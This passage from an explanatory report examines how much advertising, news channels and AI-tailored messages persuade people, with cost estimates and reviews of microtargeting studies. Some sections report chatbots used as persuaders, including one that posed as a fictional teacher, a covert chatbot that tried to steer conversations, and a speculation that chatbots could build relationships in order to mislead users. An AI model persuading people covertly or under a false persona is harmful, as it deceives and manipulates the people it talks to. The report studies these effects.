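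Online advertisements have done no better in a general election. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a randomised experiment with advertisements that people saw more than 1.1 million times, and found only a very small effect on the Democratic vote.

### Commercials for products

Sales figures alone do not show what advertising achieved. A soft-drink maker that advertises most in summer will sell more in those months even if nobody pays attention to the commercials. To avoid this problem, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, compared shops on either side of media-market borders, where shoppers face the same weather and much the same prices but see different amounts of advertising. The study covered 288 brands, mostly of the kind sold in supermarkets.

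They expressed the effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a one per cent change in advertising. For the typical brand it was about 0.01, so doubling advertising would raise sales by about one per cent. This was far below earlier published estimates. For many brands the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero.

Even an effect this small can be profitable if the brand is large and the advertising is cheap. Take a brand with $1 billion in annual sales that keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit before advertising costs. With an elasticity of 0.01, ten per cent more advertising adds 0.1 per cent to sales, which is $1 million in revenue and $300,000 in profit. If the company now spends $2 million a year on advertising, the increase costs $200,000, leaving a gain of $100,000. If it spends $10 million, the increase costs $1 million and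 the company loses $700,000.

Shapiro and colleagues found that most of the brands were spending too much, since for more than 80 per cent of them the last dollar of advertising brought in less than a dollar of profit. Only a third made money on their television advertising as a whole. An earlier version of the paper, *Generalizable and Robust TV Advertising Effects* (2020), presented the results more favourably, stressing that many brands did better with their advertising than they would have done without it.

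Companies may overspend partly because they cannot distinguish a 0.1 per cent change in sales from ordinary weekly swings, and because advertising agencies have little reason to recommend smaller budgets. The study's results do not extend to every kind of advertising. Shoppers already knew most of these brands, and a commercial that introduces a new product could have a much larger effect.

### Why a station can move people more than a commercial

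The persuasion rate can be used to compare commercials with whole stations. In the experiments by Coppock and colleagues, everyone in one group saw the advertisement and nobody in the other did, so the exposure gap was 100 percentage points. If half the participants already supported the candidate, a 0.7-point effect on voting intentions implies a persuasion rate of 1.4 per cent. The main estimate for Fox News is roughly three to six times that rate, and the estimate for Coughlin is 20 times that rate.

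Part of the reason is that a regular viewer may watch a news channel for hundreds of hours a year. The effect of Perry's advertisements faded within a week, but someone who listened to Coughlin every Sunday heard his case again before the effect of the previous broadcast had worn off. News producers also choose which events to report, and their audience may not see the programme as an attempt to persuade them.

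Competing advertisements can also cancel each other out. If two candidates have equal support and each one's advertisements win over two per cent of the other's voters, each gains one point and loses one, and the result is still a tie. The tie hides the advertisements' effect, because if one candidate stopped advertising, the other would win by 51 to 49. In presidential campaigns both sides usually have enough money to answer each other. By contrast, German radio listeners in March 1933 heard nothing from the opposition parties, and the Russian channel with the 65 per cent persuasion rate was independent at a time when the government controlled its main rivals.

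Finally, a station reaches whole communities, where people repeat what they have heard. Comparisons between districts include this second-hand influence, but an experiment that shows a film to separate individuals leaves it out. The Rwandan study suggests that it can be larger than the direct effect.

The "minimal effects" view therefore holds up fairly well for a single commercial in a contest between well-known candidates, but poorly for a station that people listen to every week or a government that controls the news. In *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), a news release from Yale University, Coppock said that even the small effects his team had found "could make the difference between winning and losing a close election". In a state where ten million people vote, the half-point change that Spenkuch and Toniatti estimated amounts to 50,000 votes, far more than the 537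 by which George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, in 2000.

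## How do generative models make tailored messages cheaper?

A broadcast campaign shows everyone the same film largely because a second film costs about as much to make as the first. Generative models remove most of the cost of making each additional version, but the sender still has to pay for people to see it. Systems that choose who sees which advertisement were already in use before these models.

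### From data to delivery

Meta has data on what Facebook and Instagram users look at and click on. Until 2021, it could also follow many of them from an advertisement to a purchase in another company's app, but a change to Apple's iPhone software then cut off most of the identifiers that made this possible. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) traces much of Meta's later automation to that loss. Estimating which advertisements led to purchases took more data than any one advertiser had, so Meta took over decisions that advertisers used to make. Generative AI has since added a new source of data. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026), Meta says it may use people's conversations with its AI to personalise their advertisements.

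Next the shop writes a brief, which can be just an objective, a budget, a country and a few pictures. In October 2026 Meta announced that advertisers could set up a campaign by chatting with its software and describe their target audience in ordinary language, according to *Meta lança ferramentas e agentes de IA para anunciantes* (2026), a report in the Brazilian trade publication Meio & Mensagem.

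The software then produces the versions. Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, a guide for programmers, gives the example of a shop that types "Buy some cool LED TV at cheap price". The software returns four alternatives, including "Get the best LED TV deals!" It can also put a new background behind a product or extend a picture to fit more places on the screen. It bases the wording on the shop's sentence, earlier advertisements and Facebook page, not on information about the person who will read it. The platform does the tailoring afterwards, by predicting which version will work on whom.

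Some tools tailor adverts to their audience earlier in the process. Digital Applied, a marketing firm with an interest in promoting such tools, described a March 2026 feature that shows the same product in different settings for different kinds of customer, though each picture is still made for a group rather than an individual.

Three months before ChatGPT appeared, Meta's *Introducing New Automation Tools to Increase Sales and Drive Growth* (2022) announced a type of campaign that automatically handled up to 150 combinations of an advertisement's parts at once. Five pictures, six headlines and five descriptions, for example, make 150 combinations. Somebody still had to produce those 16 parts, but a generative model can now supply most of them.

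Somebody also has to check the results. In the television example, one suggestion includes the phrase "an unbeatable price", although the shop had only said that its price was cheap. Meta's guide makes the advertiser responsible for reviewing the suggestions and gives no warranty that they are accurate. An advertisement created this way stays paused until the advertiser approves it. If one suggestion is unacceptable, the guide tells the advertiser to make the advertisement again without generated text. Software checks some things, such as whether a product picture is eligible for a new background, but it can't verify that the shop's price is unbeatable.

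The advertisement then competes for viewers. Meta (2024) describes a system called Andromeda that narrows tens of millions of candidate advertisements to a few thousand for each person in the short time before the page appears. Larger models then rank these by their predicted value to the person and the advertiser. In a simplified auction, suppose one shop will pay $10 for a sale and the platform estimates that this viewer has a 0.5 per cent chance of buying. Another shop will pay only $4, but the chance is 2 per cent. Showing the advertisement is worth five cents to the first shop and eight cents to the second, so the second wins. A version that suits the viewer better can therefore win a place with a lower bid. Such auctions long predate generative AI, but an advertiser with more versions to choose from has an advantage in them.

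Finally, the platform records who responds and shows the more successful versions more often. Platforms have done this for years, but the results can now also guide the writing of new versions. The trade site PPC Land reported in June 2026 that Meta's text generator was using the past performance of an advertiser's advertisements to suggest new messages. *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that by October Meta was also testing features that give advertisers insights into their advertising content.

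Feedback becomes less informative as the number of versions grows. If a shop divides a million impressions equally among 100 versions, each gets 10,000. At a click-through rate of 1 per cent, each version gets about 100 clicks, but chance could easily make it 80 or 120, so a version that is really 10 per cent better than the rest would be hard to spot. If one click in fifty leads to a sale, each version sells about two television sets, far too few to show reliably which version sells best.

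Platforms get round this partly by pooling what they learn from many advertisers. Meta (2025) describes a very large model called GEM, trained on thousands of processors, whose results improve its other advertising models. Despite its full name, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, GEM helps choose advertisements rather than write them.

### What the platforms run themselves

Advantage+ is Meta's name for settings that let its systems decide an advertisement's audience, placement, budget and creative. According to Rijo, a campaign counts as fully automated only if the advertiser sets one budget for the whole campaign, leaves the audience loosely defined and allows the advertisement to appear anywhere on Meta's services. Excluding even one placement disqualifies it. The main firm limits an advertiser can set on the audience are location and minimum age, and Meta treats other audience details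 as suggestions. Microtargeting continues, but Meta does it, and the advertiser may never learn which groups Meta chose.

Google and Microsoft both sell a similar service called Performance Max. Qiu and Mei describe it as a campaign in which the advertiser supplies goals, a budget and creative material, and the platform handles bidding and delivery across all eligible ad space. Both companies have extended these campaigns to their AI search and chatbot products.

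In 2026 Meta added tools for making the advertisements themselves. In June it introduced one for creating, testing and launching campaigns that match the style of a brand's existing material, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI push at Cannes Lions highlights social’s automation race*. PPC Land reported that WPP, a large advertising group, would build this tool into its own software, and that Meta would translate voice-overs into at least 11 languages. In July Meta added a new image model, which Social Media Today reported could restyle pictures to match existing advertisements and take stills from videos.

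By October advertisers could also turn still pictures into videos and make different versions of the same video. According to MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026), they could change the sound, length, captions and closing scene. Hale (2026) wrote in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* that advertisers would only need to provide "context and guidance". However, changing a video's captions and ending falls far short of making a new argument for each viewer.

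Software can also take over the advertiser's side. Meta (2026) offers a connection that lets another company's AI agent run an advertising account. One of Meta's business customers says the agent can make changes, check that they worked and look for anything unusual. A shop could then have one company's program write its brief and another's carry it out.

Executives told investors in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that advertisers were spending at a rate of more than $60 billion a year through its fully automated tools. That figure includes spending on campaigns with pictures and text that people made. Meta reported in 2024 that more than a million advertisers had used its generative tools to make more than 15 million advertisements in a month, which is a better guide to how much advertisers generate. That is roughly 15 advertisements each, probably more than many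 small shops would have made by hand, but far fewer than one for every customer.

### The cost of a version and the cost of a viewer

Two costs matter for comparing a single message with many:

total cost = cost per version × number of versions + price per impression × number of impressions

Suppose a campaign buys one million impressions at $50 per thousand, a high price but one that American political campaigns paid in 2024. The table shows the effect of changing the number of versions and the cost of each. The production costs are illustrative.

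| Versions | Cost of each | Production | Impressions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| 100 | $20,000 | $2,000,000 | $50,000 | $2,050,000 |
| 100 | $1 | $100 | $50,000 | $50,100 |
| 1,000,000 | $1 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $1,050,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 cent | $1,000 | $50,000 | $51,000 |

At $20,000 each, 100 films cost $2 million, forty times the $50,000 spent on impressions. If generating each film costs $1 instead, all 100 add only 0.2 per cent to the cost of the impressions. Making the films even cheaper would save almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining cost is for impressions.

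If each of a million people gets a separate message at $1 per version, production costs far more than the impressions. It costs less than they do only when a version costs under five cents. Software can probably write a short text for less than that, but a person can't check it for so little. Someone paid $30 an hour who spends two minutes on each version costs $1 per version. A sender who wants a different message for everyone must therefore send most of them unread, or restrict the model to changes that are safe to leave unchecked, such as a name, a place or a picture from an approved set.

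Real prices for generation are hard to compare, because platforms often give the tools away. *To generate ad revenue, Meta has a new job* (Sternlicht, 2023) reports that Meta's first text and image generators for advertisers were free to users of its advertising software in October 2023. Meta earns its money by selling impressions, so it gains when more businesses have ads to show. The five cents that Chen and colleagues paid to run each chatbot conversation is a February 2025 price. Neither price includes the staff who supply the material and check the results.

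Cheap production matters most to small senders. A shop that buys 10,000 impressions at $5 per thousand pays $50 for them and could never have justified a $20,000 film. Ten AI-generated versions at $1 each bring its total to $60. For a national campaign that spends $50 million on airtime, the same film adds only 0.04% to the bill.

Cheaper production could also raise the price of reaching viewers, because more businesses could make a passable advertisement and bid for the same audience. PPC Land reported that Meta's average price per advertisement rose by 10 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, while use of its production tools was spreading. Other causes could explain the rise, including a strong economy and better matching of advertisements to viewers, which makes each impression worth more to the winning bidder. The rise still shows that making advertisements can get cheaper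 without any fall in the price of showing them.

### Paying for a film or for a conversation

Campaigns care more about the cost of changing someone's mind than the cost of showing them a message. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost per person persuaded for video advertisements and for chatbots, starting with two survey experiments on how persuasive each is once people are paying attention.

The first was the experiment on college tuition for undocumented immigrants, in which a chatbot and a three-minute video were about equally persuasive. It was run in December 2024 with more than 5,100 participants. The chatbot was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, and the researchers told it to use simple language, listen, acknowledge feelings and answer objections. In a typical conversation, the participant wrote about 100 words and the chatbot about 260. For half the people who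 talked to it, the chatbot posed as Nicole, a teacher in El Paso, but this made no detectable difference.

Because a three-minute video is much longer than a normal campaign advertisement, the researchers ran another test in March 2025 with real advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. They compared these with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on nearly 5,300 people, and added two issues, transgender people's use of public toilets and a conservative case against raising the minimum wage. The chatbot did somewhat better than the advertisement on the minimum wage and somewhat worse on toilets. Across all three issues, almost the same share of people ended up agreeing, though the advertisements did slightly better on a finer five-point scale.

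The cost comparison depends on how much a sender must pay for somebody's attention and how much of the laboratory effect remains outside the laboratory. For video, Chen and colleagues used the campaign price of $50 per thousand impressions, or five cents each. They started with an effect of five percentage points after five weeks and assumed that only 1 per cent of it would remain in an ordinary campaign. That leaves 0.05 points, or one person persuaded for every 2,000 impressions, which cost $100.

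For the chatbot they kept the full five points, so one conversation in 20 persuades somebody. They tried three ways of finding people to talk to it:

- Ordinary advertisements on Meta's platforms produced conversations at $3.68 each, including the cost of running the model. Twenty of them cost about $74.
- Advertisements that offered people $1 to take part brought the price down to $2.64, or $53 per person persuaded.
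- Recruiting through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants, cost about $2.39 per conversation, or $48 per person persuaded.

Chen and colleagues call these costs per vote, but they measured support for policies, and someone who changes their mind about college tuition may still vote for the same party. The five-point effect is also lower than the appendix's figure for the tuition question, which is about seven points for both the video and the chatbot. Using seven would cut all the cost estimates by more than a quarter without changing their order.

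### How much of the laboratory effect survives?

The estimates assume that video has 1 per cent of its laboratory effect and the chatbot has 100 per cent. The 1 per cent was the lowest guess in the researchers' survey of experts; the median was 14 per cent. The next table applies each rate to both methods. Chen and colleagues calculated only the $100 for video and the $48–74 for chatbots; the other figures are derived from their data.

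| Share of the laboratory effect that survives | Video, per person persuaded | Chatbot, per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,780–7,360 |
| 14% | $7 | $341–526 |
| 100% | $1 | $48–74 |

At the experts' median estimate, video costs about $7 per person persuaded, a small fraction of the chatbot's cost even if the chatbot keeps its full effect. Video is cheaper than the cheapest chatbot option if it keeps slightly more than 2 per cent of its laboratory effect. If both methods lose the same share of their effect, video is about 50 to 75 times cheaper, because a video impression costs five cents and a chatbot conversation costs dollars.

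The researchers chose such a low figure because field experiments on campaigning often find effects close to zero, and experts tend to overestimate how well they can predict persuasion. The chatbot's laboratory effect could justify a smaller discount, since the people who answered the ordinary advertisements had chosen to talk to it without being paid. But many participants said little. When the researchers offered $1, participants typed nothing in 59 per cent of conversations. Counting only conversations in which the person made at least two statements raises the cost of that method from $53 to about $73. Participants from Prolific, who had produced the laboratory effect, also engaged more than people who came from Meta's platforms. Some discount is therefore probably justified, though nobody has measured how much.

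The estimated cost of persuading someone by video also depends on other assumptions. Google's figures for unskippable YouTube advertisements were $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand impressions, far below the $50 that campaigners reported from the 2024 election. At Google's prices, even the 1 per cent assumption gives a cost of $5 to $16 per person persuaded. The experts estimated the effect one day after viewing, but Chen and colleagues applied the discount to an effect that had already faded for five weeks, so they counted some of the fading twice. However, the cost could be higher for short advertisements, because their effect might fade faster. The five-week effect came from the three-minute video, and nobody followed up the people who saw the shorter advertisements.

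Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots might be cheaper but were much harder to use on a large scale. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500. A month of unskippable YouTube advertisements could reach 42 million viewers and persuade 21,000 of them even with the 1 per cent discount, or 294,000 with the median discount.

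The researchers' figures for Meta's platforms are less certain. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 had a conversation with at least two statements. If 130 million adults responded at the same rate, the campaign would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people, more than the estimate for YouTube. But the researchers' university connection may have encouraged people to respond, and the platform's delivery system targets the people most likely to click. People reached later would probably be less willing to talk, so each conversation would cost more as the campaign grew.

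### Is attention the real limit?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and false news focused on the cost of producing content, when the bottleneck was reaching people. False news was already free and plentiful online, but most people saw very little of it, and a small group of very active users consumed most of it. Because people's attention is limited, more false stories would mostly go unread. Personalised stories faced the same problem, since generative AI did not directly improve the systems that deliver them.

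They also doubted that personalisation would work well, partly because language models had no direct information about individual users. That objection has weakened, since a sender can put facts about a person into the model's instructions, as Salvi and colleagues did in their debates. The point about attention has held up better. In *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that the large effects many people had predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen, partly because the intended audience was hard to reach.

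The argument applies less well to advertising, because scarce attention limits how many messages reach people but does not determine how persuasive each one is. A false story has to attract readers, but an advertiser has already paid for the viewer's attention and can put a better message in the same place. If tailoring makes that message more persuasive, the advertiser gains without showing more advertisements.

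Chatbots pose a bigger challenge to the argument, because they already have an audience. Simon and colleagues mentioned in a note that chatbots might form relationships with people and then mislead them, but set the idea aside as speculative. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots had 121 million users a day by March 2025. A company that runs one of these services doesn't need to buy advertisements to start a conversation. If each conversation costs five cents and one in 20 changes somebody's mind, persuading a person costs $1, about what video would cost if it persuaded people as well outside the laboratory as in it.

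That sum depends on users being willing to discuss the company's chosen subject. The covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested often failed to raise its topic, and had little effect when it did. People who come to a chatbot for help with a recipe or a spreadsheet may not give their attention to an argument about basic income. A political party or a shop without a popular chatbot would also have to pay for access to somebody else's, so it would be buying attention again.

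## When can a tailored message beat the best single message?

Tailoring can beat the best generic message only if people differ in which message works best on them. It is not enough for some people to be easier to persuade than others. The gain from tailoring is:

gain = average effect when each person gets their own best message − effect of the message that is best on average

### Two groups and two messages

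Suppose a town has equal numbers of renters and homeowners, and a campaign for a new tram line has two messages. Message A promises cheaper travel and message B promises higher house prices. The table shows how many percentage points each message adds to support for the tram.

| | Renters | Homeowners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to everyone | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B to everyone | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Each group's best message | 6 | 4 | 5 |

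The best single message is A, with an average effect of four points. Perfect tailoring yields five, so the gain is one point.

If B moved homeowners by only one point, A would be the best message for both groups and tailoring would gain nothing, even though A moves renters three times as far as it moves homeowners. The campaign could still save money by showing A only to renters, which would be microtargeting without tailoring.

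The campaign also has to know who rents and who owns. Suppose it classifies 75 per cent of each group correctly. Three-quarters of renters then get A and a quarter get B, for an average of 5.25 points, while homeowners average 3.5. The overall effect is 4.375 points, and the gain falls to 0.375. At 60 per cent accuracy, which is still better than chance, the overall effect is four points, the same as sending A to everyone.

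### Comparing tailoring with a weaker rival

Many experiments compare tailored messages with something worse than the best single message, which can make tailoring look more effective than it is. If every renter in the town got B and every homeowner got A, the average effect would be 2.5 points. Correctly matched messages would average 5 points, double the effect of mismatched ones but only a quarter more than the 4 points from sending A to everyone. Choosing a message at random for each person would average 3.75 points. Tailoring with 60 per cent accuracy would beat that, but would do no better than sending A to everyone.

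Health leaflets were an early use of tailored messages. In 2007 Seth Noar and colleagues pooled studies of tailored printed material on subjects such as smoking and diet. They found a small average benefit, and its size depended partly on what the comparison group had received.

Later political studies often compared tailored messages with weaker alternatives than the best single message. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, showed survey participants one of five advertisements attacking Joe Biden, and found that advertisements chosen by a predictive model did better than ones chosen at random. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, compared political advertisements that matched the reader's personality with ones that did not. These comparisons can show that it matters who gets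 which message, but not that a campaign would lose anything by sending its best advertisement to everyone.

### Personality and Facebook advertisements

The best-known field test of tailoring has the same problem, but its published figures allow a fairer comparison. For *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues showed 3.1 million women on Facebook advertisements for a British beauty retailer. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by their "Likes", the pages and interests they had endorsed. In an older database of personality tests, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. The researchers wrote advertisements for each type and showed both versions to both audiences.

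Women who saw an advertisement matched to their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw a mismatched one, but no more likely to click. The next table shows purchases per 100,000 people reached, calculated from the study's figures.

| | Introverted audience | Extraverted audience |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements for introverts | 15.9 | 11.4 |
| Advertisements for extraverts | 8.1 | 14.4 |

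If the introvert and extravert audiences were the same size, showing each the advertisements meant for it would produce 15.1 purchases per 100,000. Showing everybody the advertisements for introverts would produce 13.6, so the gain from tailoring is about 11 per cent, much less than the 54 per cent advantage over mismatching. Even the 11 per cent is uncertain, because it depends on extraverts preferring the advertisements meant for them. Those advertisements led to 117 purchases by extraverts, compared with 90 from a slightly smaller audience of extraverts who saw the advertisements for introverts, and chance could explain a gap of that size.

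In another test, people high or low in openness, a trait that includes curiosity and a liking for novelty, saw advertisements for a crossword app. The advertisement designed for people low in openness led to more installations in both groups, although the difference among people high in openness was small enough to be due to chance. Matching advertisements to personality therefore had no advantage over showing that one advertisement to everyone.

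A third test used the audience that a games company already targeted, people who liked similar games. Their Likes suggested that they were introverted, so the researchers replaced the company's slogan, which began "Ready? FIRE!", with one about winding down after a hard day. Installations per person reached rose by 15 per cent. The new slogan was meant for everyone in this audience, so the data had helped the company find a better generic message for its customers.

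Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook had not delivered the advertisements at random. Its software favours people who are likely to respond, so the introverts who saw one version may have differed from those who saw the other. In the crossword test, one version reached 18,210 people low in openness and the other 8,926. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accepted that such software can undermine field studies but argued that it was very unlikely to explain their results. *The A-B Test Deception*, a later paper on online advertising experiments, warns that uneven delivery can bias comparisons even in the randomised tests that platforms offer to advertisers.

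### Cambridge Analytica

The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica made similar methods notorious. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, said in 2016 that the firm could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. The firm worked for Donald Trump's campaign that year. According to *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), it used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements.

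The inquiries that followed were mostly about privacy. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission found that the firm had deceived Facebook users about the data it collected through a personality app. Britain's Information Commissioner concluded in 2020 that the firm's methods were largely standard and used widely available technology, and that some people inside the company had doubted its public claims. Neither body measured whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote. Even accurate personality profiles would have helped only if people with different personalities needed different advertisements, and the results from Matz and colleagues give weak support for that.

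### The penalty for a wrong guess

A tailored message can backfire when it reaches people it wasn't meant for. The political scientists Eitan Hersh and Brian Schaffner ran survey experiments in which candidates appealed either to a particular group or to a broad one such as the middle class. Members of the particular group rarely preferred the narrower appeal, and people outside it penalised the candidate enough to erase any gain. Religious conservatives were the clearest exception. Republican candidates did better among born-again Christians when they appealed to religious conservatives than when they appealed to the middle class, but Democrats who made the same appeal did worse.

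In the tram example, suppose that message A annoys homeowners and moves them two points *against* the tram. B is then the best single message, with an average effect of 3.5 points. Perfect tailoring still yields five points, so its advantage over the best single message rises from one point to 1.5. But if only 60 per cent of people are sent the right message, tailoring yields 3.2 points, which is less than sending B to everyone. When a message puts off part of the audience, tailoring is therefore more valuable to a sender with good data but riskier without it.

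### How much does a sender need to know?

Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested tailored messages against a strong alternative. MIT News' *Study*, published by the university where several of them worked, describes two rounds of survey experiments in 2022. In the first round, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many videos about a policy or read basic information about it. The policies were an immigration bill and universal basic income. The researchers used the results to train a model that predicted which video would work best on which kind of person.

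In the second round, they randomly divided more than 5,000 new participants into four groups. One group saw the video that had done best overall, another saw a random video, a third saw the video the model chose for them, and the fourth got only the basic information. The model's choices were up to 70 per cent more persuasive than the best single video. That is a large relative gain, but the absolute gain depends on how persuasive the best single video is. If that video moves support by two points, the tailored choice would move it by up to 3.4 points.

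The model did as well with one well-chosen fact about each person, such as their party, as it did when also given others, such as their age and moral values. A campaign could therefore get the whole benefit of tailoring from a few versions aimed at large groups, without a detailed profile of each voter.

The benefit varied a good deal between the two policies, however, and was smaller in another experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting was often a good idea but "clearly not mind control". He added that political campaigns, which have no sales records, get little feedback to help them improve their targeting. LSE's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) describes a climate experiment in which very narrow messages had no particular advantage over a simpler appeal to the majority, although people disagree about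 climate policy in many different ways.

Other studies suggest that detailed data can matter. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* estimated how messages would affect the light bulbs people chose. With 20 facts about each person, tailored messages cut the average energy score of the chosen bulbs to 1.84, compared with 1.88 for the best uniform message. With ten facts, the scores were 1.86 and 1.87, so most of the advantage disappeared.

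In *Causal machine learning reveals heterogeneous effects of loss versus gain framing* (2026), Bösch, Müller and colleagues found a much larger benefit from detailed data. They worked with a European retirement-savings company that reminds customers each year how much more they can save with a tax advantage. In 2021 and 2022, the company randomly assigned 41,207 customers to one of two reminders. One warned them not to lose the tax advantage and showed a red bar chart, while the other invited them to benefit from it and showed a grey bar chart.

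On average the wording made little difference. The researchers estimated that 4.53 per cent of the 2022 customers would have made an extra payment if all had received the warning, and 4.12 per cent if all had received the invitation. They used the 2021 results to train a model on 13 facts about each customer, including age, past payments and the skills the person's job required. They estimated that 6.86 per cent would have made an extra payment if the company had used this model to choose each customer's wording in 2022. Simple rules, such as one wording for women and the other for men, did no better than sending everyone the warning.

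There are reasons to be cautious about so large a gain. The company never used the model to choose its messages. The researchers calculated the result from customers who had been sent a message at random, which is a sound method but less convincing than a direct trial. Their figures also imply that about 5.1 per cent of the 8,378 customers for whom the model preferred the invitation would pay after receiving it, but only about 0.1 per cent would pay after the warning. It would be extraordinary for a few changed words and a red bar to deter nearly everyone who would otherwise have paid. A conventional statistical test on the 2021 data found no significant differences between kinds of customer. Another company would need to repeat the experiment before anyone could count on a gain of this size.

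### Testing many messages and sending the winner

A sender can also test many messages on a sample of the public and show the best one to everyone, without using personal data. American campaigns now do this routinely. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments from the 2018 and 2020 elections, covering 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns and more than 500,000 respondents. The testing company Swayable had run the experiments for Democratic and other left-leaning clients. It randomly assigned people to watch either a campaign video or a public service film on a subject such as texting while driving, then asked how they would vote.

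The average advertisement moved voting intentions by 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the election. After allowing for chance, the standard deviation of the advertisements' effects was about half the average effect, so an advertisement one standard deviation above average moved voting intentions about 1.5 times as much as the average one.

In the 2020 contests below the presidency, advertisements had an average effect of 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the effects follow a bell curve and a campaign measures ten advertisements perfectly, the best one will have an effect of about two points on average. Real tests are less accurate and will sometimes miss the best advertisement, but even a smaller improvement would reach every viewer, with no risk of sending someone the wrong version.

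Hewitt and colleagues found no good substitute for testing advertisements. Research assistants recorded features such as each advertisement's tone, speaker and use of facts, but the features that predicted success in one election usually did not in another. Campaign staff may also be poor judges. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that they tend to assume that what works on them will work on swing voters, who are generally older and less interested in politics.

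Testing costs money, both to produce the losing advertisements and to recruit people to watch them. In simulations of a Senate campaign, Hewitt and colleagues found that it would pay to spend roughly 10 to 13 per cent of the media budget on tests. Testing would help rich campaigns more, because they could afford larger tests and would show the winner to more people. The simulations assume that an advertisement that does twice as well in a survey will also do twice as well on television, and nobody has properly tested that. Testing seems to have become common. Swayable, which has an interest in promoting it, says in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it ran tests in 2025 for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts.

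Tailoring needs more test data than picking the best single advertisement. If 10,000 people test ten advertisements, each advertisement has 1,000 viewers. Splitting those viewers into five equal groups to find the best advertisement for each leaves 200 per advertisement in each group, too few to separate advertisements whose effects differ by a point or less. The groups may also not differ much in how they respond. Coppock and colleagues found similar effects on Democrats, Republicans and independents, and the results from Swayable's archive were broadly similar for men and women.

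Generative models can supply more drafts to choose from, whether a campaign sends everyone the same message or tailors messages to different groups. A campaign could generate a hundred drafts, test them and send only the best one, or use the same test results to see whether any large group clearly responds better to a different draft. If the results are unclear, sending everyone the overall winner is safer.

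## Do messages that language models tailor persuade more than their generic ones?

A campaign can test its drafts on thousands of people to learn which message works on whom, but a language model that tailors a message to one reader usually has no such results. If the sender says that the reader is a religious woman of 70, the model uses patterns from its training to write something that might suit her. Tailoring helps only if that message persuades her more than the model's generic one, which may already be good.

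### Experiments that found a gain

For *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular personalities or moral values. They ran seven small experiments with 1,788 participants in total. Most of the experiments compared a message tailored to one kind of person with a message tailored to another. For example, 120 people compared an iPhone advertisement for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" with one for "someone who is reserved and quiet". The more extraverted they were, the more they preferred the first. The researchers tested 33 such effects across the seven experiments, and 20 were statistically significant.

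Only the last experiment included generic advertisements. The researchers knew the personalities of its 297 participants from earlier surveys. ChatGPT wrote each person one advertisement for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike trainers, both based on that person's strongest trait. People who saw the tailored Rome advertisement first said they would spend $117 more on the trip than people who saw a generic one first. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both versions, the difference was $58. For the trainers, there was no significant difference in either comparison.

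Nobody in this experiment bought anything. The generic advertisement was also a weak comparison, because the researchers gave each person one of five that ChatGPT had written from a one-line request, without first testing which was best. They had ChatGPT tailor advertisements to only one personality trait, because when they gave it several, it wrote a sentence for each in turn.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, used GPT-3 and then ChatGPT to rewrite real political advertisements from Facebook in Britain in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. About 800 people in each experiment rated ten advertisements. They rated ChatGPT's versions slightly higher when these matched their own openness, while the result for GPT-3 narrowly missed significance. Both effects were smaller than the one the researchers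 had found with the original advertisements, some of which happened to suit open people better than less open people.

Simchon and colleagues calculated that matching would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. They counted anyone who would rate the advertisement above the middle of the scale as persuaded. They did not measure whether anyone's political opinions changed, and they had no generic version for comparison.

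The live debates run by Salvi and colleagues are better evidence, because the researchers measured people's agreement with a proposition before and after. Their best-known result, an 81 per cent increase in the odds of greater agreement, compares GPT-4, given six facts about its opponent, with a human debater. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data, which is a different comparison.

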